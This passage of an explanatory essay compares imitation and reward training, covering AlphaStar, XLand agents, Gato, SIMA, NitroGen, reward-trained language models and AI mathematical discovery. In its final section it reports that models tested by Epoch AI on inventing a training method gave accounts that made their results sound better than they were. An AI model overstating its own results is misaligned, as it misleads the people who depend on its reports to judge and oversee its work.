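| The same, with the penalty and rewards for human build orders | 1,540 |

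An agent that first learned by imitation and then trained just to win scored only 84 points higher than one that learned by imitation alone. Most of the remaining improvement came from keeping the agent close to human play while it learned to win. So human games helped in the second stage as well as the first.

Self-play was clearly far less efficient in StarCraft than in Go. But this experiment doesn't show that self-play could never learn StarCraft from scratch, because each learning run had only ten billion steps, which would have taken a little over two days at the speed of the main training run.

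One reason is that even random play produces useful results in Go. AlphaGo Zero never has more than 362 moves to choose from, its games end after at most 722 moves, and one side always wins. In StarCraft, a player acting at random would rarely destroy all of an opponent's buildings, so two such players would have little to learn from.

Search probably matters even more. AlphaGo Zero has the rules and the full board position, so it can look ahead from any position and usually find a better move than its network first suggested, which gives it something to learn from on every move. AlphaStar does no such search. To look ahead, it would have to estimate what its opponent was doing out of sight and consider far more actions.

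StarCraft strategies are also hard to discover a little at a time. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that fights well with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it will do worse at first because it doesn't know how to use them. To learn that aircraft are worth building, it would have to happen to follow a precise plan for thousands of steps. The problem is like the maze with forty forks, and a recording of a human game shows one solution. DeepMind concluded that, without some prior knowledge, even the league would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

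Human games may also have limited what AlphaStar could discover. Liu argues that the penalty and the build-order rewards encouraged it to copy people instead of exploring new tactics. AlphaGo Zero had no such restrictions when it developed its new corner sequences.

### What did the replays show?

Shortly after DeepMind published these results, the essay *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* argued that they were less impressive than they sounded. Its author, who used to watch a lot of StarCraft II, was impressed that reinforcement learning worked at all in such a complicated game. To succeed, AlphaStar must have learned concepts like "attack this unit" or "stay out of that unit's range". But the author thought it had learned hardly any strategy, and that it carried out a few good builds for each race superbly without adapting much to its opponent.

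In the essay's most memorable example, AlphaStar, playing Terran, trapped its new units between its own factories. Terran factories can fly out of the way, but AlphaStar instead destroyed one of the buildings and began to rebuild it before the units had left. Readers traced this game to a version from the middle of the league training, so it is weaker evidence about the final version.

Liu studied 90 replays and came to similar conclusions. In 93% of its games as Zerg, AlphaStar built a second base and then attacked with the same type of unit. In one game it attacked Lurkers, which are invisible to a player without a detector. AlphaStar could have built a detector, but its army went back and forth for minutes while the Lurkers shot at it. It had learned to defend against "cannon rushes", in which a player secretly builds cannons near the enemy's base, but it lost to a human who changed the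 usual layout slightly.

Professional players were more divided. Diego Schwimer, who advised the project, called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual", while Grzegorz Komincz, one of the two professionals it had beaten in 2018, said he could still spot weaknesses. Both could be right, since a player can have a strange style and still use it in every game. Being predictable also did AlphaStar little harm in these tests, because it played anonymously and most opponents had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how easily a repeat opponent could exploit it.

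One of the essay's claims has less support. The author thought AlphaStar's Terran and Protoss agents were weaker against human Zerg players because they had never practised against a good Zerg player in a long game. AlphaStar's own Zerg agents, in the author's view, relied on early attacks. In the final tests, however, Protoss won 10 of 12 games against Zerg and 25 of 30 overall, which is the same proportion. Terran won 10 of 15 against Zerg and 18 of 30 overall. These samples are small, but they show no obvious weakness against Zerg.

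### Could this training ever produce causal reasoning?

The essay attributes these failures to a lack of causal reasoning. A human player can think, "If I build this, they could respond with that, so I'd better build something else." In the league, an agent with the bad plan has to lose to an agent with the right response before training gradually favours a better plan. The author thought that exploring as many strategies this way as people do would take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.

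The essay goes further and says that known reinforcement learning methods could never produce genuine causal reasoning. At best, they would produce a policy that acted as though it had reasoned, after a very resource-intensive process of eliminating bad strategies.

One commenter replied that AlphaGo Zero's network plays very well without any search, including in positions it never saw in training, and asked what "genuine causal reasoning" would add. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the full AlphaGo system that beat Fan Hui.

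The author answered that the game tree search built into AlphaZero had contributed to its skill. The search did contribute during training, but the finished network can play without it, so training can turn some of the results of looking ahead into quick judgements. That doesn't mean the network has learned everything the search can do, since adding search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Playing well in new positions of a familiar kind is also easier than dealing with a new kind of strategy, such as the rings that trap KataGo.

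The essay's concession makes its thesis hard to test, because no game could distinguish a player who reasons from a trained policy that makes all the same moves. AlphaStar's trapped units and its trouble with Lurkers are evidence that it had not learned such a policy, but they don't show that training could never produce one. The remaining disagreement is about the resources this would take. The commenter regarded causal reasoning as one more type of computation that training could eventually find, but agreed that finding it by reinforcement learning alone would take a long time. The commenter guessed that matching a human might take a network with between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million, and wondered whether copying could replace much of the reinforcement learning.

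The essay's observations about fixed builds and poor responses have mostly held up, but its predictions have been less accurate. The author guessed that DeepMind had given up on beating the best players. Soon afterwards, a newer version of AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four games out of five, and the author withdrew the guess. But another player at the same event reportedly won seven games out of ten against this version.

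In late 2020 the author still held the broader thesis and thought that the language model GPT-3 also lacked anything like a causal model. The word "never" now looks too strong, because language models trained by imitation and then by reward write out reasoning of the form "if I did this, they would do that" before they act. Someone could still deny that this is genuine causal reasoning, but they would need a better test than AlphaStar's mistakes.

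Language models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they don't show that reinforcement learning could have produced this reasoning by itself. They are closer to what the commenter hoped copying would achieve, because the text they learn to predict often includes people's reasons, whereas AlphaStar's replays recorded only what players did.

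## Does training on many games and tasks make a system general?

DQN and AlphaZero needed a new network for every game, so an obvious next step was to train one network on many games. Researchers have tried this with score maximisation and with imitation. In both cases, broad training usually made it easier to learn new tasks that resembled the old ones. Researchers have found it much harder to build agents that work out an unfamiliar game within a few attempts, as people do.

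### Having skills and acquiring them

A single network that plays a thousand games might have learned each one separately. It might then be no more general than a thousand specialist networks with a switch that selects the right one for each game. Such a collection would be useless at any other game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, therefore treats playing an unseen game as an additional test.

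To run such a test, researchers keep some tasks out of training. The result depends on whether the system has to succeed at the first attempt or gets several attempts and can remember the earlier ones. Researchers may also train it further on the new task, which they call fine-tuning. A good score after fine-tuning proves little by itself, because an untrained network might have learned the task just as quickly. A fair test compares the system with a network that learns the new task from scratch, using the same data and computing power.

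It also matters how new the task is. An unseen Procgen level, for example, is a much smaller change than an unseen game.

### A generator of games

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes each task as a combination of a landscape, a game and the other players. The landscape has ramps, platforms and movable objects. The game gives each player a goal built from a few relations, such as holding, seeing or being near something. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, who tries to stay unseen. The agent sees the world in first person, knows its own goal, and earns a point for every step at which the goal is met. A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

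Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The training program therefore kept selecting tasks on which the agent did better than random play but not yet well. Without this selection, the score the agent could reach on 90% of test games fell by about 65%. DeepMind trained five generations of agents this way, and each generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one.

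The final agent was tested on 11,746 generated tasks that it had not trained on. It earned some reward in every one that a person could have completed, though a single step of reward was enough to count. It also averaged 585 points out of 900 on 42 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

Its failures are informative:

- It fell into a chasm and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place where it could get trapped.
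- It built a ramp to reach a higher floor in one task, but failed tasks that required several ramps.
- It had to get another player onto a certain floor. The other player was following it, so it only had to walk there, but it never tried this to see what would happen.

Stooke and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent on some of the hand-written tasks, which raised its score from 39% to 77% of the maximum reward. A network trained from scratch for the same time got 9% and failed completely on most of the tasks. The fine-tuned agent even learned to lead the other player to the right floor. The extra training took only half an hour of computing, but its 100 million steps would be about five months of continuous play at normal speed.

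Training on many tasks can also help an agent learn a new task that it fails at first. *Kinetix* (2024) describes an agent trained by score maximisation on randomly generated physics levels. The agent could not control a simulated hopper or walker at the first attempt, but it could after fine-tuning. Agents trained from scratch did not manage this consistently. On one other level, the broadly trained agent learned more slowly than one trained from scratch.

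### Learning within minutes

AdA, the successor to the XLand agents, doesn't need fine-tuning to improve. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand about what happens when objects meet. For example, two objects that come close together might vanish, and a different one might appear. The agent often can't see the rules, so it has to try combinations and may hit a dead end. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent remembers what happened.

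The network's weights don't change during these trials. AdA adapts by using its memory, like the policy that predicts coin tosses by keeping count of the results. Training to maximise score led AdA to experiment because it had up to six trials at each training task, and finding a hidden rule early increased its reward in later trials.

AdA improved on more than 80% of the generated test tasks when it got more trials. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved over 13 trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast as the players. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are more informative than the scores.

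People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In one of them, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA could solve some tasks that people couldn't, probably because the controls were too difficult for them.

The comparison also leaves out AdA's earlier practice. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, all in XLand, which is more than 400 years of play at its normal speed. The human players had far less practice in XLand, but they had used tools elsewhere. On Chollet's account, AdA's quick learning in a new task would therefore count for less than a person's. Still, score maximisation had produced a network that learns, rather than just a collection of skills.

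### One network, 604 tasks

Gato is the best-known early attempt to get similar breadth from imitation. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network of 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, image captions and conversation. They turned all the data into tokens and trained Gato to predict the text and actions, as a language model predicts words. Most of the demonstrators were other programs, each trained on its own task by score maximisation.

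Gato scored more than half as well as the specialist programs on over 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so training on a wider range of tasks seems to have made Gato somewhat less skilled.

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training to see whether Gato could learn new ones. They had hoped to teach it by showing it a demonstration, but its memory was too short to hold enough of one, so they fine-tuned it instead. They used a smaller version of Gato and varied what it had learned beforehand:

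| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | All the data helped most. Text and images alone didn't help. |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All the data helped most. Text and images alone made learning worse. |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Other tasks in the same 3D world were enough. Text and images also helped. |
| Boxing on the Atari | Nothing helped. A fresh network seemed to do better. |

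The apple task looks fairly realistic, which may be why practice with photographs helped. Reed and colleagues suggest that earlier training didn't help with boxing because the game looks so different from the rest of the data. But training some versions on dozens of other Atari games didn't help either.

Gato did much better with a real robot arm. Its training data had only shown the arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning that included 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained on the task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's earlier training therefore helped a lot, but the new task was very close to one it had already been trained on.

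### Unfamiliar commercial games

Commercial games are a harder test because nobody designed them to share rules. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes the games researcher Julian Togelius, who said that earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games hadn't succeeded.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in several 3D games. It learned mainly by imitating people. According to *One Agent, Many Environments*, it completed 34% of its tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, while the players it had copied completed 60%. But it succeeded over 1.5 times as often as versions trained on a single game, so in this case training on many games also improved performance in familiar ones.

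SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) adds a language model. The team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model, first on recordings of people playing and then by score maximisation on tasks whose results a program could check. In its training games, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to that of experienced players.

The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had never practised, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, while the first SIMA did so in two. In both games, SIMA 2's overall success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. On their first attempts, people who had never played these games completed about 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team describes SIMA 2 as approaching this level.

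Comparing SIMA 2 with people's first attempts favours it most. The team used first attempts because people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks. SIMA 2's memory is too short for it to build up experience like this as it plays. Minecraft is also not entirely new to it, since Gemini had learned from text and images and the internet has a great deal about the game. ASKA came out in 2024, so it is a better test of unfamiliar games, although it shares skills such as gathering wood with the training games.

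Gemini's knowledge was not enough by itself. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

SIMA 2 could also practise a new game, ASKA, without human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts. SIMA 2 then trained on the results. On a fixed set of tasks, it initially succeeded at less than a quarter. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience. Some of this improvement might reflect how the Gemini model scores videos rather than better play. But when the team told an agent that had practised this way to advance through the game, it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

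NitroGen relies on imitation alone and has no language model. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, using videos that showed the player's controller on screen so that a program could read which buttons the player pressed. They left one game out of the initial training, then fine-tuned NitroGen on that game and compared it with a network trained on the game from scratch with the same data and computing power.

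Earlier training raised NitroGen's rate of completed tasks by an average of 10% in a game viewed from above and 25% in a 3D action game. In an experiment on the action game with little data, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. These are relative gains, so a 52% gain could mean an increase from 25% to 38%. NitroGen had apparently learned useful skills that many action games share, but not those specific to a new game.

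Other recent results also favour breadth:

- *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes an agent that copied rule-based programs in two or three browser games. It completed the first task in 26 and 24 out of 30 runs of two new games. The best alternatives managed 19 and 12.
- *D2E* (2025) tested a model that doesn't play but watches videos and infers what the player pressed. In an unseen game very different from its training games, it scored nearly 28%, while a single-game version scored about 12%.
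- *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that an agent with over 20,000 hours of recorded play beat GPT-5 and other general-purpose models of the time on various tasks in a shooter, a 3D simulator and web games. Since untuned Gemini models had so much trouble with game controls, this says less about the value of breadth than a comparison with a fresh network would.

### Was it the objective, the worlds or the network?

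The number of tasks is a poor measure of variety. XLand has 12 kinds of object, so "hold this object" gives 12 goals and "put these two objects together" gives another 66. The generator can combine such goals into more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. Yet hardly any XLand tasks require using one object to move another, and AdA failed at this after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks. More tasks of the same kinds or a larger network would probably not have helped much. The XLand agent that fell into the chasm had the same problem.

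Within the range of situations XLand covers, larger networks and more varied tasks both helped. Bauer and colleagues found that AdA did better when trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million. Larger networks gained more from the extra tasks and adapted better over repeated trials. However, a network with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million unless it first learned from a smaller teacher network.

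Gato's Atari results may also be due to its small size. Reed and colleagues kept the network small enough to control a robot in real time, and they expect a larger one to do better. The training data may also have mattered, since only about a fifth of it came from Atari. SIMA 2 lost some of its general abilities when it learned to play, though the SIMA Team calls the losses modest. Compared with the original Gemini model, its scores fell by about 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test.

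Breadth helped both imitators and score maximisers, so the objective matters less than one might expect. The main difference is that AdA learned to experiment, while Gato and NitroGen did not, but their training gave them little chance to learn this. Reed and colleagues recorded Gato's demonstrators while the demonstrators were still learning, then mostly kept the runs that scored at least 80% of what the finished expert did. This removed most of the early mistakes, which would have shown how a learner improves. NitroGen receives only one frame at a time, so it has no record of what it has already tried.

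An imitator could instead copy the whole learning process, including the failures. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned a reinforcement learning method from recorded data. If this works in complicated games, the problem with Gato was the choice of recordings more than imitation.

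## Does reward training give language models abilities that imitation did not?

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. Rewarding it for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics and programming problems, then sharply raises its scores on such problems. Researchers disagree about whether this stage creates new abilities or only makes the model use those it learned from text more reliably.

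### How one update works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually clean example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. After pretraining a model to predict text, developers often have it imitate worked solutions before they introduce rewards. DeepSeek skipped the worked solutions for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

In each round the model writes 16 answers to the same question. A program compares each final result with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Suppose that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for using the required layout.) The update depends on how each answer did relative to the others:

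$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the $i$-th answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a routine one.

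Training then adjusts the model to raise

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability the adjusted model gives answer $i$, divided by that answer's probability when the model wrote it. The total rises when answers with positive scores become more probable or the others become less probable. The "clip" removes any further benefit once a probability has moved by more than a set fraction, so that one lucky answer can't change the model too much. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. AlphaStar had a similar penalty for departing from human play. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 updates, so R1-Zero could gradually move far from its starting point.

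If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the average reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, at least one of the 16 answers will be right in about 28% of rounds, but if it answers correctly only once in a million tries, there will almost never be a right answer to learn from.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. R1-Zero's answers also became much longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work, often after writing "wait".

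DeepSeek took this as evidence that a model can develop sophisticated reasoning by itself, given the right incentives. It also reported that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. So R1-Zero had probably been trained on many examples of people, and perhaps machines, checking their work. The scores show that reward greatly changed what the model did on its first try, but they don't show whether it could have done the same before reward training.

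### Could the model already solve these problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the base model, meaning the model before reward training, many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ tries is right. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would solve the problem within 100 tries with probability

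$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The share of problems a model solves within many tries can fall while its single-try score rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2% of tries, and reward training raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to zero. Its average single-try score rises from 2% to 30%, but the average share of problems it solves within 100 tries falls from 87% to 50%.

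Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on competition problems and tested it on others. Its score on a single try rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems it solved within 256 tries fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The base models also caught up in programming and in problems with pictures, and changing the reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. On the 2024 AIME, a reward-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved the same 19 plus four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model find its good answers sooner but does not give it new ways of reasoning.

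Lucky guesses by the base model may exaggerate this pattern in mathematics, but they don't explain it. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to six of the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of them. The results for programming were similar, and they point out that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

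It is hard to decide what counts as being able to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited tries even a terrible model would solve everything. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model will solve it 36% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but for practical purposes it has gained the ability to solve the problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this kind of argument and concludes that reward training, by improving the simpler steps, can build complex reasoning that the base model lacked.

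### What if the training goes on for longer?

*ProRL* (2025) argued that Yue's result holds mainly in subjects on which the base model had already been trained heavily, and that longer training can extend the model's abilities in other subjects. The ProRL models trained for much longer than usual, with several measures to keep them exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference model.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of ProRL's developers, compared these models with their base model question by question, with up to thousands of tries at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve.

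*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the base model matched the reward-trained model on 120 AIME problems at 256 tries. The table shows how the results of reward training can differ between one try and many.

| Task, model and largest number of tries | One try, before → after | Many tries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, 256 tries (Yue and colleagues) | 10% → 28% | 69% → 64% |
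| AIME 2022–2025, Qwen3-4B, 256 tries (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) | 10% → 20% | 62% → 61% |
| Hard graph colouring, ProRL, 2,048 tries (Wu and colleagues) | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% |
| Counting legs, ProRL, 1,024 tries (Wu and colleagues) | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% |

On a few other tasks, ProRL kept its lead however many tries Wu and colleagues allowed. This is consistent with reward training sometimes adding real ability, but doesn't prove it. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success on each try is below about 1 in 2,700.

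ProRL is a poor test of reward against imitation because its base model had already learned to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained partly by reward. Wu and colleagues were therefore comparing a lot of reward training with imitation of a reward-trained model.

Yue and colleagues found that this kind of imitation, known as distillation, expanded the range of problems a small model could solve, and raised the share it solved at every number of tries. Distillation therefore added abilities that direct reward training hadn't, but the larger model had gained those abilities at least partly from reward.

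### Four words in a hundred

Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the choices that make a reward-trained model better. They had the base model, Qwen3-4B, write solutions, and compared its preferred next token at each point with the reward-trained version's. The two differed at about 4% of tokens. Using the reward-trained model's choice at only those points recovered 90.5% of the improvement in single-try performance.

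The reward-trained model often began with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to begin with this word recovered 35% of the improvement. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at places picked by a fixed rule cut its accuracy from 10% to under 5%. The reward-trained model used "Wait" far more often than the base model, so it had apparently learned something about when to use it.

With 256 tries, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61% for the reward-trained model alone. The reward-trained model's own result at 256 tries therefore understates how useful its choices are. Reward training taught it some good decisions but also made its answers more alike, which is a handicap when it gets many tries. Zhang, Lu and colleagues add that the mixture uses both models at every step, so it doesn't prove that reward created reasoning the base model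 lacked.

### The edge of competence

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell what reward training added. To avoid this uncertainty, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied reward training at different levels of difficulty, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

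On problems of the familiar lengths, reward training made the models more likely to succeed on the first try but not within 128 tries, as Yue and colleagues had found. But when the models were rewarded on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, they solved more of them within 128 tries. They also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had hardly ever solved. Reward training worked much less well when it started with problems that were far too hard.

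Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested the same kind of problem in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reward training carried the skill over when the new setting made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not when it made up 0.1% or was missing. Imitation apparently has to provide a starting point, though it can be very small.

Other experiments with artificial tasks mostly agree:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had to chain several sub-problems together. After seeing examples with two parts, they learned from reward to handle three to five. Without any such examples they made no progress, although they could do each part separately.
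- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reward-trained models learned to solve games with more numbers than in training, using expressions whose structure they had never practised.
- In *OMEGA* (2025), reward raised scores on familiar types of mathematics problem, but scores stayed near zero in most cases where the solution needed a new strategy.

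I think these results largely settle the disagreement between Yue's group and ProRL, because each mostly described problems of a different difficulty. They also suggest that the base model limits a single round of training more than it limits the whole process. A model that has learned to solve problems with 14 operations may now succeed occasionally at 18, and training on those successes can improve it further. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play this way, because self-play always supplied an opponent at its own level. Zhang, Neubig and Yue likewise recommend choosing problems at the edge of a language model's current ability. But their models had only 100 million parameters, and adding an operation to an arithmetic problem is much easier than finding a slightly easier version of an unsolved problem.

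Outside help can also make hard problems solvable for a model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems the model can barely solve or can't solve at all, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reward. This improved results both when the model had one try at each problem and when it had 256. Because the method combines imitation with reward, the results don't show how much reward alone would have achieved.

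### Do the skills survive a change of rules?

The studies that allow many tries mostly test models on familiar kinds of question, but Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules after training. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training a model to imitate example answers.) In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. In both tests, the instructions stated the new rule.

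Success in the card game under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% after reward training and fell to 3.4% after imitation. In the navigation task, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reward training and fell to 1.3% after imitation.

The drop to 1.3% suggests that the imitator had stopped using the instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) offers the explanation that the instructions never changed during training, so the model could learn the task without using them. CoinRun had the same problem, because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Imitators trained on varied instructions, with worked reasoning as well as answers, matched or beat reward-trained models on the paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also notes that Chu's imitators were not trained on long worked reasoning.

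This doesn't explain why the reward-trained models, which had also practised only one rule, got better under the new one. One plausible reason is that they learned from their own answers, so training disturbed less of what they could already do.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, identified another unfairness in such comparisons. Reward training typically uses many answers to each question, while imitation often uses just one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reward training raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation with one answer per question did worse than reward training. When imitation used as many answers as reward training had, about 138,000, the difference disappeared. Most of these answers were wrong, but including the wrong ones helped, perhaps because a wrong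 answer can contain many correct steps. Replacing a tenth of the answers with ones from a larger model made imitation better than reward training.

But most of the answers in the best mixture came from a reward-trained model. The experiment shows that imitation can pass on general skills just as well as reward can, given good enough answers to imitate. It doesn't show that imitation could have produced those answers. If a reward-trained model learned only from its right answers, it would in effect be imitating its own successful attempts, much as AlphaGo Zero imitated its own search. So the two kinds of training may differ more in where their examples come from than in how they change the model.

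### Can these systems make discoveries?

In June 2026, Richard Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", gave an account of discovery in which the source of the examples is central. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton thinks a system makes discoveries in three steps: it produces different options (variation), tests them (evaluation) and keeps using the ones that work (selective retention). He finds this pattern in evolution, the scientific method, planning and reinforcement learning.

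Plain generative AI can vary its output, but Sutton says it has no way to evaluate its new ideas, so it doesn't keep them. He excludes it for this reason, although he thinks it is useful for jobs like summarising that don't call for novelty. He includes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, because a program can check each step of a formal proof, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because tests can check its code.

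Sutton's account offers another way to understand the dispute about many tries. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time isn't much use alone, because its user can't tell which of 100 answers is right. Given 100 answers and a program that recognises the right one, the model and program together solve the problem 87% of the time. The program adds evaluation without changing the model. Reward training adds retention by making the successful kind of answer more likely next time.

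Imitation is also important in this account. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". A pretrained model's variation is far from blind, since R1-Zero could solve some AIME problems before it received any reward. Roitblat had objected that something other than reward must make the search manageable, and in language models that something is mostly the imitation of human text.

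The strongest evidence that such systems can discover things comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. In December, GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and that a computer had checked the proof of the main result. Models also improved quickly on set problems. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%.

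These proofs can't have been copied from people, since nobody had written them down. That makes them much better evidence of new results than any AIME score. But the proofs don't show how much reward training contributed, because the systems also used pretraining, extensive search and automatic checking. The source of the ideas is also partly disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

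One engineering result looks more like skilful execution than a new idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that improved a program used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, until it performed more than 15% better than the best human versions. The experts who set the task said the system's strategy was similar to that of the best human programmers, but the system executed it better.

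The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method for training AI. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that they chose a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The tested models had never seen this technique and had to find one that worked as well. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports also made the results sound better than they were.

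The agents failed even though the task had a clear check, which was how much the new method improved a model. The difference from mathematics is probably the time and computing power each check takes. A computer can check a step in a proof almost immediately, but testing a training method means training a model, so the agents could try far fewer ideas. Noisy experiments may also make it harder to know which ideas to keep.

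The test was also hard for any researcher. Epoch AI chose only one human method, and it was one that had succeeded, while most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. So the result is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably do such work in October 2026, but weak evidence about what reward training can achieve in principle. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

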